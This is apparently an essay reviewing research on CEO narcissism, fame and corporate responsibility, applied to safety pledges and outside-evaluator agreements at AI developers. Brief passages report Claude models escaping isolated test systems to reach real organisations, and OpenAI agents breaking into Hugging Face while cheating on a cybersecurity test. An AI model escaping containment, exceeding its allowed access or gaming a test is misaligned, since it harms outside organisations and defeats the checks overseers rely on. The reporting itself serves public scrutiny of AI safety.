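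The two coefficients also make the size of the main result uncertain. They sum to −0.202, much larger in magnitude than the −0.032 that Tang and colleagues report for CSR as a whole. A seventh of −0.202 is −0.029, close to that figure, so their overall index may be an average of the seven categories rather than a sum. In that case the main effect of narcissism, 0.119, would be about a third of a standard deviation of the index, not a twentieth.

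The grouping is a poor guide to visibility because it follows the trend in coverage since 1995, not the amount. A category that fell from 1,000 articles a year to 900 would count as less covered than one that rose from 10 to 50. Employee relations, where workplace safety would belong, is in the group with steady or growing coverage, while product quality is in the other group even though a dangerous product can dominate the news.

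Hubristic leaders showed a similar split. When linked companies did less CSR, the hubris effect became more negative in the five categories with steady or growing coverage (−0.140, p = .034) but not in the other two (0.028, p = .597). The acclaim view doesn't explain this, because hubristic leaders supposedly don't need acclaim. Press coverage may instead make leaders of both kinds more aware of what other companies are doing.

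The media split therefore provides little support for any of the three claims. It concerns how leaders react to other companies and doesn't measure whether they move resources from one kind of work to another.

### Talk and conduct

A company can also make its responsibility more visible by talking about it. Talking costs less than most conduct, so a leader could seek acclaim this way without cutting anything. The risk is decoupling, in which a company's claims run ahead of its conduct. When the claims are about the environment, people call this greenwashing.

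*CEO narcissism, power, and corporate SDG reporting* (Awuah, Elbardan and Yazdifar) examines how companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, report on the Sustainable Development Goals. The United Nations adopted these 17 goals in 2015, on matters such as poverty and climate change. Companies can choose whether to report on them and have a lot of freedom in what they write, so the reports are a convenient place for self-promotion.

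In 325 observations from 2018 to 2022, companies with more narcissistic chief executives reported more, though the link was weaker among older chief executives. More reporting was not associated with better company performance. Awuah and colleagues conclude that the reporting is largely symbolic, but this doesn't follow from the performance result, because a company that cuts its water use may help people living nearby without profiting from it. To find out whether the reporting is symbolic, researchers would need to compare it with what the companies did.

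The study provides some evidence against the view that narcissism scores merely reflect power. Powerful chief executives reported less on the goals, while narcissistic ones reported more. If the two measures captured the same thing, both would normally be linked to more reporting or both to less.

*Chief Executive Officer Narcissism and Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (Effah, Wang and Su, 2025) found that, across 81 companies listed in Johannesburg, South Africa, between 2014 and 2022, those with more narcissistic chief executives had lower environmental, social and governance ratings. This is the opposite relationship, found with a measure closer to companies' conduct.

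It is tempting to combine the two results and conclude that narcissists talk more and do less. But the companies are in different countries, and narcissistic leaders in London may have done more as well as said more. The effect of narcissism on the gap between talk and conduct is

effect on the gap = effect on talk − effect on conduct

with both measured on the same scale. The British study estimates only the effect on talk, and the South African study only the effect on rated performance. The South African result also sits badly with the claim that narcissistic leaders add visible work. A lower overall rating could mean that they did less of everything, or that some other part of the rating fell by more than visible work rose.

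The few results on the gap do not suggest that narcissists widen it. In the Indian study of virtue talk, companies with narcissistic leaders came closer than others to the legally required CSR spending, though the public could check that spending.

Chowdhury (2026), in *To what extent does the personality trait of CEOs influence greenwashing behaviours*, tested whether several CEO personality traits were associated with greenwashing among American listed companies from 2007 to 2022. Only overconfidence had a significant direct association, and companies led by overconfident CEOs did less greenwashing. The lack of a significant direct association for narcissism is weak evidence, because it comes from a master's thesis and doesn't rule out a modest association.

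Boastful language is not good evidence of a gap either. *Navigating the corporate ego* (2025) examines 1,659 firm-years from large British companies and reports that those with better environmental, social and governance performance used more self-promoting language in their annual reports. Companies may boast because they perform well. Boasting may also improve their ratings, since rating companies rely heavily on what firms publish. The study measured the companies' language, not their chief executives' narcissism, so it cannot show whose idea the boasting was.

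### More good and more harm

Researchers can also look for signs of neglect in the harm companies do. If narcissistic leaders neglect safety and internal controls, their companies should have more accidents, violations and scandals.

In a meta-analysis of 420 studies, Ozgen and colleagues found that narcissism is associated with more CSR and also with more corporate social irresponsibility. This is the broadest evidence that good and bad conduct can rise together under the same leader, so a net score can mislead. Suppose one more unit of narcissism adds 0.5 points of strengths and 0.4 points of concerns. A researcher who subtracts concerns from strengths will report an effect of 0.1, although both rose considerably. Some of the weak results on total CSR could come from this cancellation rather than differences between countries.

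The finding on CSR supports the claim that narcissistic leaders add responsible work, though Ozgen and colleagues' overall result doesn't separate visible work from the rest. The finding on irresponsibility is consistent with neglect of low-visibility work, but irresponsibility can take other forms. A company could maintain its safety budget and still do harm by pushing through a reckless acquisition or misleading its customers.

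Good and bad conduct also tend to occur together whatever the leader's personality. Ozgen and colleagues found a moderate positive relationship between the two across companies. Large companies, for example, have more opportunities for both and attract more scrutiny. Longer-serving chief executives did less of both. Narcissists may do more of both because they are bolder and start more projects, without diverting resources from one to the other.

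The harm may also come first. A leader whose company has polluted a river may fund a nature reserve to repair the company's reputation. In that case, a failure in less visible work leads to the visible work, which is the reverse of crowding out. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether donations rise before or after the harm becomes public.

Riera and Iborra (2023), in *Looking at the darker side of the mirror*, examined how serious the harm was by asking experts from different professional backgrounds to judge the conduct of 84 Spanish companies. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives behaved more irresponsibly, as did those with more powerful ones. All 84 companies had already done something irresponsible, so the study can't show whether narcissistic leaders are more likely to cause harm at all.

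Riera and Iborra attribute the result to a lack of empathy and a tendency to ignore what others say, not to a shortage of money. If donations drain the safety budget, the board can protect that budget, but if the leader ignores warnings from the people who run the plant, the board also needs a way to hear those warnings directly.

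## Whether fame has the same effect as narcissism

The studies so far examined narcissistic chief executives, but the question about AI developers is about famous ones. Some famous leaders may be no more narcissistic than their peers. Whether the evidence applies to them depends on how fame and conduct are connected.

### Three routes from fame to conduct

People who want attention may be more likely to become famous. If so, fame itself has no effect, and famous CEOs favour visible corporate responsibility work because more of them are narcissists. They would have favoured it before they became famous.

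Fame may also change the leader. Someone who reads flattering profiles for years may come to believe them, or may feel obliged to keep playing the character they describe. Either change would appear only after the leader became famous.

Fame may instead bring closer scrutiny. More reporters check a well-known leader's promises, so empty ones are riskier to make.

| Route | Visible work | Low-visibility work |
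|---|---|---|
| Attention-seekers become famous | More, even before the fame | No more, and perhaps less |
| Fame makes the leader overconfident | Less, except whatever earned the fame | Less |
| Fame ties the leader to a public image | More if it suits the image | Little change, unless it takes up the leader's time |
| Fame brings scrutiny | Fewer empty claims | More, but only where outsiders can check |

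All of these explanations could apply at once. Finding that companies with famous leaders donate more doesn't show which one is responsible, so when donations changed and whether low-visibility work also changed matter more than the total.

### How much narcissism comes with fame

Leaders can pursue fame, but they don't fully control whether they get it. Timothy Pollock, who helped develop two of the main theories of chief-executive celebrity, told the Academy of Management that unusual behaviour makes leaders newsworthy. A shy founder with an unusual company could therefore become famous without wanting the coverage.

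Suppose, for illustration, that narcissism correlates at 0.3 with fame and at 0.10 with CSR, and that fame has no effect of its own on CSR. Fame and CSR would then correlate at only 0.03 (0.3 × 0.10). Reliably detecting a correlation that small would take about 8,700 independent leaders, far more than any study of celebrity is likely to have.

If fame followed a normal distribution, the most famous 1% of leaders would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in fame, and so about 0.8 above it in narcissism. Their companies would still do only 0.08 standard deviations more CSR. This calculation is rough, particularly because press coverage is far more concentrated on a few people than a normal distribution would allow.

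The usual index of CEO narcissism counts prominence in press releases and relative pay, both of which fame can raise, so researchers can't simply use it to measure how fame correlates with narcissism. If a chief executive who earns twice as much as the next executive gets a 10% rise for winning an award, the pay ratio goes from 2 to 2.2 and the narcissism score rises too. Researchers may therefore have labelled some chief executives narcissistic who were only famous.

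### Leaders who believe their own press

Hayward and colleagues theorized in 2004 that chief executives who accept the exaggerated credit journalists give them become too confident in their own ability. They then persist with the actions that made them famous, even when those actions stop working.

In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Celebrity CEOs might be hazardous to firms' health, says CU-Boulder professor* (2004), Hayward said that celebrity CEOs come to "see themselves as invincible". He thought this had contributed greatly to the corporate excesses of the preceding years.

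This is a theory of hubris, although narcissists may be especially willing to accept the flattering account. Hubris and narcissism had opposite associations with CSR in the S&P 1500 study, so if fame mainly makes leaders overconfident, their companies should do less CSR of most kinds. However, leaders might persist with the projects that made them famous, such as by expanding a literacy programme even after the evidence showed that it didn't teach children to read.

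That article by Hayward and colleagues is purely theoretical. In 1997, Hayward and Hambrick found that chief executives who had recently been praised in the media paid higher premiums for the companies they acquired, and that their shareholders lost more on the deals. But they used the praise as a measure of hubris and did not observe the executives' confidence. A praised leader might also overpay because the board has stopped objecting, which would be an effect of power.

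### Leaders held to a public image

In *The shackles of CEO celebrity* (2018), Lovelace, Bundy and colleagues argue that fame has no single typical effect. They argue that chief executives become celebrities by being cast in one of four recognisable roles (creator, transformer, rebel or saviour) rather than for their achievements in general. The role shapes how leaders see themselves and what others expect of them, which confines them to the behaviour that goes with it.

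The theory is about strategy in general, but it has clear implications for CSR. The public might expect a creator to announce a new technology for cleaning rivers and a transformer to overhaul the company's whole supply chain. A rebel might win more admiration by refusing to sign an industry pledge than by signing it. A saviour, famous for rescuing a company in trouble, can play that role after a factory fire but would get little public credit for the inspections that would have prevented it.

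On this account, famous leaders should differ from one another more than they differ from unknown ones. The average effect of fame could be close to zero even if fame strongly influenced each leader, much as the audience view expects differences between countries to cancel out. To test this, researchers would have to sort leaders by role before looking at their companies' CSR, because sorting them afterwards would make it too easy to find a role that fitted the results.

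Other researchers expect fame to increase CSR whatever the role. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Celebrity CEO, identity threat, and impression management*, argue that celebrity chief executives use CSR to protect their identity and status as celebrities. This motive resembles the narcissist's need for applause, but a famous person with ordinary self-esteem could also have it, because they have that status to lose. A leader protecting a reputation should also act mainly when it is in danger, whereas a narcissist should want admiration all the time.

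*Generating Press, Bold Ideas, and Stubbornness* (2016) combines the two lines of thought by proposing that celebrity chief executives become rigid in their business strategy and also fixate on increasing CSR. Neither proposition has data to support it yet. The second is hard to reconcile with the evidence on hubris unless CSR helped make the leader famous.

### Returns, pay and time after an award

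Researchers can use awards to study the effects of fame because each one has a date. But judges give awards to leaders whose companies have just done unusually well. Those companies would probably do less well the next year even without an award, since part of any exceptional year is luck.

In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) compared award-winning chief executives with others who could easily have won but didn't. According to their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they used a logit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict who would win an award from the characteristics of the company and its chief executive. They paired each winner with the non-winner who had the closest predicted probability of winning at the time, then checked that the two groups looked alike before the award.

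To see why the pairing matters, suppose a winner's company returns 30% in the year before the award and 8% in the year after, a fall of 22 percentage points. The matched company's return falls from 29% to 14%, or 15 points. Then 15 points of the winner's decline would have happened anyway, and only the other 7 could be due to the award.

Malmendier and Tate found that after chief executives won awards, they performed worse than they had before and worse than matched non-winners. Their pay rose, both in dollars and relative to that of other top executives. They spent more time on activities outside the company, such as sitting on other boards and writing books. Their companies also became more likely to manage earnings, or use accounting choices to make profits look better. The effects were strongest in companies with weak corporate governance.

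The results on outside activities are the most relevant to low-visibility work. A chief executive writing a book has less time to ask why a plant keeps reporting near misses. But Malmendier and Tate did not measure what the winners neglected, and a capable deputy may have handled that work.

Matching also can't remove differences that the researchers didn't observe. A leader who wants attention may lobby for the award when an equally successful one doesn't, so the winners could be more narcissistic than their matches. But a stable trait can't easily explain why the winners did worse than they had before the award. Either the award changed the winners, or it freed them to act on wishes they already had.

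### The burden of celebrity

In *The Burden of Celebrity*, Wade, Porac and colleagues (2006) studied an annual *Financial World* magazine contest in which over 1,000 chief executives and business analysts rated corporate leaders. Each year the contest awarded one gold medal, 10 to 12 silver and about 175 bronze. The researchers followed 278 S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 1996 and mainly compared each company with itself over time.

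On the day after a medal was announced, share prices rose by about 0.25% more than expected. Over the following year, the shares' performance relative to expectations depended on how the researchers set those expectations.

| Measure of the medal's effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Return from day 3 to day 240, compared with the company's past pattern | −8.23% (p < .01) |
| Return from day 3 to day 240, compared with the S&P 500 | +2.38% (not significant) |
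| Return in the medal year, compared with the same company's other years | −8.33 points (p < .01) |
| The same, with the previous year's return taken into account | −11.18 points (p < .01) |
| Return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' funds) | −0.26 points (not significant) |

The medallists' companies did worse than they had before, though not clearly worse than the market. The comparison with their past pattern probably exaggerates the decline, because the researchers estimated that pattern over a period ending 46 days before the announcement, when many of these companies were having the run of strong performance that earned the medal. The estimate that accounts for the previous year's return is more persuasive, and larger. But profitability didn't change, so there is little sign that the medallists began running their companies badly within a year.

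Wade and colleagues suggest that a medal raises investors' expectations so much that good results disappoint them. This could happen without any change in the leader's behaviour. The researchers also accept that they can't rule out hubris, since investors may have been anticipating risky decisions.

Winning a medal raised a chief executive's total pay by about 10% that year, and each medal from the previous five years added almost 5%. The premium for past medals depended on profitability, and when return on equity was negative, past winners earned less than leaders without medals whose companies had done equally badly.

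These awards are an imperfect measure of celebrity. A bronze medal from one's peers in the paper industry shows professional esteem, but most newspaper readers would never hear of it. Voters were also asked to consider a leader's contribution to the industry, the community or the nation. Responsible conduct could therefore help a leader win the medal, which makes it harder to use such contests to show that fame increases CSR.

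### Whether scrutiny keeps famous leaders honest

The pay penalty is some evidence that boards hold famous leaders to a higher standard. That standard is lenient, because return on equity was negative in only about a ninth of the observations, and past medals raised pay in the rest.

Boards could also apply that standard because return on equity is published. The case for scrutiny is weaker when there is no published figure or the leader can manipulate it. Malmendier and Tate's finding on earnings management suggests that fame can encourage manipulation. A leader whom everyone expects to succeed has more reason to make mediocre results look good.

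The incentives are easy to set out. If a leader cares only about reputation, an empty claim is worth making when

benefit from the claim > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a leader gains 10 from making an empty claim and loses 40 if it is exposed. The claim is worth making as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If the leader becomes twice as famous, the gain and the loss may both double, to 20 and 80, which leaves the threshold at 25%. Fame therefore deters empty claims only if it makes exposure more likely, or if the public punishes famous leaders so harshly that the loss grows by a larger proportion than the gain.

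Fame probably makes a CEO more likely to be caught breaking a promise to donate, because a reporter can call the charity. It may make almost no difference to a promise about internal security, because outsiders can't inspect the systems, however interested they are in the CEO. Scrutiny should therefore improve low-visibility work mainly where an auditor, a regulator or an employee can make it visible.

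Malmendier and Tate found the strongest effects in weakly governed companies, which fits this reasoning. Press attention alone didn't prevent the problems there.

### What studies of fame and CSR have found

Few studies relate a chief executive's fame to CSR, and even fewer separate visible CSR work from less visible work. Direct evidence on decoupling is even scarcer. The finding on earnings management is the closest evidence available, but it concerns financial accounts rather than CSR.

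The most useful study compared award-winning chief executives with others before and after the awards. Winners went on to do more external CSR, which the public sees more easily, and less internal CSR. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-winners from the change among winners.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External CSR, winners | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
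| External CSR, others | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Internal CSR, winners | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Internal CSR, others | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |

The estimated effect of the award is +0.4 on external CSR and −0.3 on internal CSR. The subtraction removes the effects of lasting differences between winners and others, including narcissism, as long as those effects stay the same from year to year.

Companies seem to shift towards visible work after their CEOs become famous, and attention-seekers' better chances of becoming famous can't fully explain this. Similarly, Fortune 500 companies with narcissistic leaders did more external CSR and, on weaker evidence, less internal CSR.

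The method assumes that winners and other leaders would have changed in the same way without the award. But a company that had already begun a publicity campaign might win its leader an award and be planning larger donations anyway. Narcissism could still matter if an award gives narcissistic leaders the power to do what they always wanted, or if they react to praise more strongly than others do. Gloor and colleagues' research on sustainability coverage supports the second possibility, because leaders' responses to praise depended on how narcissistic they were.

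Research on Chinese companies generally uses broader scores. *Star CEOs and ESG performance in China* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,222 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2006 and 2019. They report that star chief executives improve environmental, social and governance performance through extreme confidence and pressure to appear legitimate. The pressure fits the scrutiny explanation, but the role of confidence is puzzling because overconfident American leaders did less CSR.

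People in the two countries may expect different things of a confident leader, or "extreme confidence" may differ from hubris as the American researchers measured it. Li and colleagues used ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, which can't by itself show whether star CEOs improve performance or become stars because of it.

*Uneasy lies the head that wears a crown* (2025) examined celebrity chief executives and CSR at Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2020. The link between the two was no different in industries where conditions changed quickly. Leaders in those industries have more reason to rethink old commitments, so stubborn persistence with an outdated programme should have been easier to see. In *The Role of Celebrity CEO in Enhancing Corporate ESG Performance*, Chandra, Anita and colleagues (2024) studied the same question at listed Indonesian manufacturers, again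 with overall performance as the outcome.

These scores combine external and internal CSR, so fame could raise them even if internal work that the public doesn't see declines.

Moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel entitled to do less afterwards, could explain that decline. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) applies the idea to chief executives and treats prestigious awards from Forbes, Fortune and Ernst & Young as the source of the licence. It builds on Chu and colleagues (2024), who found that companies developing green technology may reduce other CSR, particularly when the technology wins public recognition.

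Whether moral licensing applies to awards is debatable, because a prize for business success is not a good deed, and a leader who wins one may feel talented without feeling virtuous. Licensing also explains only why leaders would do less internal CSR after an award, not why they would do more external CSR. The desire to protect a public image explains the increase more easily, and limited time might explain the decrease.

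### How much of the evidence carries over

If attention-seekers are simply more likely to become famous, the evidence on narcissism applies to famous leaders, but more weakly. With the illustrative correlations above, even leaders in the top 1% for fame would show about four-fifths of the effect of one standard deviation of narcissism, which is itself small. A particular leader's fame would be a very weak guide to how their company treats low-visibility work.

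If fame makes leaders overconfident, the evidence on hubris applies to them and almost none of the evidence on narcissism does. The hubris evidence suggests that their companies do less corporate responsibility work and cause more harm. Such a company might make fewer announcements than its rivals and neglect its internal controls, so outsiders who watched only for showy gestures would miss the problem.

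A leader tied to a public image pays attention to an audience, as a narcissistic leader does, but has no fixed preference for donations or pledges. The leader's behavior depends on the image. The evidence on narcissism would be a good guide to the behavior of someone famous as a benefactor, but a poor guide to that of someone famous for defying convention.

Scrutiny works against the narcissism evidence wherever outsiders can check a claim. Where they can't, it leaves any preference for visible work in place.

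The results after awards are a better guide to famous leaders than any of the narcissism studies, because they follow the same people as their status changes and don't depend on measuring personality. They suggest that fame can shift effort towards visible work even in leaders who were never unusually narcissistic. The evidence is mainly one study of external and internal CSR, with support from Malmendier and Tate on how winners spend their time. Both are about award winners, most of whom are far less famous than the few chief executives the general public would recognise.

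## What this implies for safety work at AI developers

Some AI developers have famous leaders and safety work that outsiders can barely see, so if companies favour visible work anywhere, they are likely to do so there. None of the studies described so far covered AI developers as a group, so the evidence has to come from comparing what these companies promised with what they did next. Nobody can infer a chief executive's personality from that record of company behaviour.

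### Work that outsiders see and work they don't

Visible safety work at an AI developer includes the chief executive's essays, public pledges, open letters and research teams with memorable names. Less visible work includes securing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. It also includes isolating test systems from the outside world, and incident response, which means containing a failure and finding its cause.

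Outsiders tend to notice low-visibility work only when it fails. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from cybersecurity test systems that should have had no connection to it, and then got into real organisations' systems. Until Anthropic disclosed this, the public couldn't have known whether the test systems were properly isolated.

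Visible and low-visibility work overlap, because a published document can change what happens inside a company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, the company applied the policy's third level of protection for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

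But a policy like this constrains a company only until the company rewrites it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy listed the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company's main list of revisions did not flag the dropped promise. A marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it, but few people would have looked there.

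A company can also make quiet work visible by describing it. In March 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company planned to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices and had confirmed building an in-house security team. Outsiders still can't count the sweeps or tell whether a sweep would find a well-hidden device.

Companies have good reasons to say little about their safety work, so their silence is poor evidence that they neglect it. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

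| Safety work | What outsiders see | What they can't easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's essay | The argument and the author's name | Whether the company's plans changed |
| Pledge of resources | The promised amount | How much the safety staff received |
| Published safety policy | The rules | Whether staff follow them |
| Securing weights | A general description, if the company gives one | Whether the defences would stop a thief |
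| Sealed test systems | Failures that someone discloses | Failures that nobody discloses |

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The best-known gap between a safety pledge and its fulfilment began on July 5, 2023, when OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised that, over four years, the effort would receive "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is the processing power that models need.

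The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, and the company's supply was likely to grow. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled that each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of the machines it had at the start would provide 20 units a year, or 80 over four years, which is about 5% of the total. The wording could also mean a fifth of the first year's supply alone, which would be 1.3% of the total.

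In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never allocated even the computing power it had promised. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, at least eight more people had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

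These accounts come partly from unnamed sources, who may have wanted more resources for their own work. Still, several people agreed on the central fact, and it fits the pattern the acclaim view predicts, because the public could see the pledge but not the allocation.

The episode is weaker evidence that visible safety work crowds out hidden safety work, because Leike complained about products, not essays or pledges. If product teams took the computing power, cancelling every safety announcement would not have freed any more of it for the safety team.

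### Scoring companies on what they publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed up to the same eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company credit only if the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

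| Commitment, or part of one | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | 100% |
| Joining a forum for sharing safety information | 100% |
| Taking part in a forum that shares information about risks | 43.8% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |
| Sharing information with governments | 12.5% |

(The results section of the paper gives 22.9% for weight security, but the individual scores listed there work out at the 17% in the abstract.)

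At first sight, the companies in the table seem to favour appearances. All 16 had joined a forum, but Wang and colleagues found that only seven belonged to one that clearly shared information about risks. Eleven scored zero on the security of their model weights, and none got full marks.

The method itself favours visible work, however. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing gets a zero, so the average score for a task depends on two things:

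published score = share of companies doing the work × share of those that publish evidence of it

A score of 17% could mean that only 17% of the companies protect their weights and all of those disclose it, or that every company does and only 17% disclose it. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it. But they note that for each part of the weight-security commitment, at least one company published evidence of meeting it, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

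Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is less likely to explain these scores, because a company that offers such rewards wants researchers to know about them. The shortfall therefore looks real, but a preference for visible work doesn't explain it, since a reward scheme is fairly visible.

Some of the zero scores on weight security may not matter much either. Several of the companies largely use other developers' models, and a company that publishes its weights has little reason to guard them.

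The three companies that scored best on model weight security, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were all among the top four overall. This doesn't support the idea that visible work takes resources away from security, but it doesn't rule it out either, because these companies may publish more about everything.

Narcissism is also unlikely to explain much of the spread in these scores, which have a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. If its correlation with them were 0.10, the figure used earlier to illustrate a small effect, companies whose leaders were one standard deviation more narcissistic would score about 2 points higher on average, less than the 3.3 points a single indicator is worth. With only 16 companies, a study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.65 or stronger, so researchers would learn little even with a good measure of the leaders' narcissism.

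### The promise to let evaluators in

The pledges of September 2026 are a better test because they were promises to show low-profile work to someone outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was partly responding to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

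The first proposal from Anthropic's chief executive was that each developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

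The terms took longer to settle. Reuters found in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Under the main terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

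OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with others at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Much like that of internal risk staff, with listed exceptions | Selected models, records and researchers for each project |
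| Length | Ongoing, under the pledge | Short pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | Different for each evaluator; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Checks on whether the company keeps its own promises | METR can publish findings on company practices | None of the four projects does this, according to thezvi |

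By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had done most of what it promised, though only one evaluator had the full level of access. OpenAI had begun providing access, but it wasn't yet "employee-like". OpenAI called these agreements a first phase and planned wider access for Transluce in early 2027, so it may still reach that level.

The lack of a check on company practices matters most for decoupling, the gap between a company's stated policies and what it does. Apollo is doing important work on whether models could secretly act against their developers, but that work won't show whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

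Even full access would have limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said that test results may reveal little about how models behave in other settings. The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for its work. The two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

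On September 29, between the pledges and these agreements, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- technical and operational controls on models
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
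- a board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator

Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments because nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them. The 2026 accord gives that job to auditors and directors, but it names no common auditor and sets no testing method. An evaluator who reports only to the board also won't help the public tell which companies are careful.

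It is also weaker than the September pledges, since a company can hire an auditor without giving the auditor anything like an employee's access. OpenAI presented its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and thezvi considers that claim plausible, but OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

### Why safety work might tilt towards announcements

The press gives chief executives of AI developers a lot of personal credit for safety, but an engineer who keeps a test system sealed for a year is unlikely to appear in a headline. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI a must-read. Coverage of the September essay likewise presented the plan as Amodei's, although its first step depends on METR's staff and on the Anthropic employees who have to answer their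 questions.

Writing essays also takes up a leader's time, which raises the same concern as the books that award winners write. Amodei published at least four essays on AI policy and its risks in 2026, including *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. But the September essay was more than visible work, because its main result was that METR's staff got desks inside the company.

Companies also announce safety work before they finish it because announcing is quicker. Altman could promise access for evaluators in a single post, but OpenAI took about two months to sign its first agreements. If a company makes a new pledge every few months and each takes a year to fulfil, an outsider who checks at any one moment will find unfulfilled pledges, even if the company eventually keeps them all. The outsider needs a longer record to tell whether it does.

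The record also depends on what journalists choose to report. They are more likely to cover a missing fifth of the computing power than another month without a theft. Known cases of broken promises are therefore a poor guide to how often companies break them. These cases could make broken promises look more common than they are, but they could also make them look less common, because neglect that nobody leaks goes unreported.

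### Staff and evaluators as an audience

The head of an AI developer may want to impress, among others, researchers who understand the technology and can see much more than a newspaper reader can.

Employees can make it harder for a leader to neglect safety work. OpenAI's staff revealed what had happened to the computing pledge, and several of them left. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that Amodei's September call for a slower pace came after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. Because colleagues who have seen the test systems are harder to impress with an essay, such departures can push a leader towards real changes.

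Evaluators have influence too. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. METR's proposal may not have caused the change, but Anthropic gave an outside group the right to publish findings the company might dislike.

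Letting evaluators work inside the company is hard to explain as a search for easy applause, because it makes empty claims riskier. A leader could reduce that risk by choosing a friendly evaluator or a narrow question, so the breadth of access is a better sign of intent than the announcement. METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough to be risky for a company that is only pretending to care about safety, while the four OpenAI projects carry less of that risk.

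Giving up money would be good evidence too, since a leader can get favourable coverage for much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that it doesn't always.

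Staff can act as an audience only if they feel free to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, OpenAI has lost some of its best-informed critics, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

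### When a rival makes the same pledge

In the peer test, companies with narcissistic chief executives did less CSR when linked companies did more. Altman did the reverse when he matched Amodei's pledge. If he had mainly wanted to stand out, he might have announced something different.

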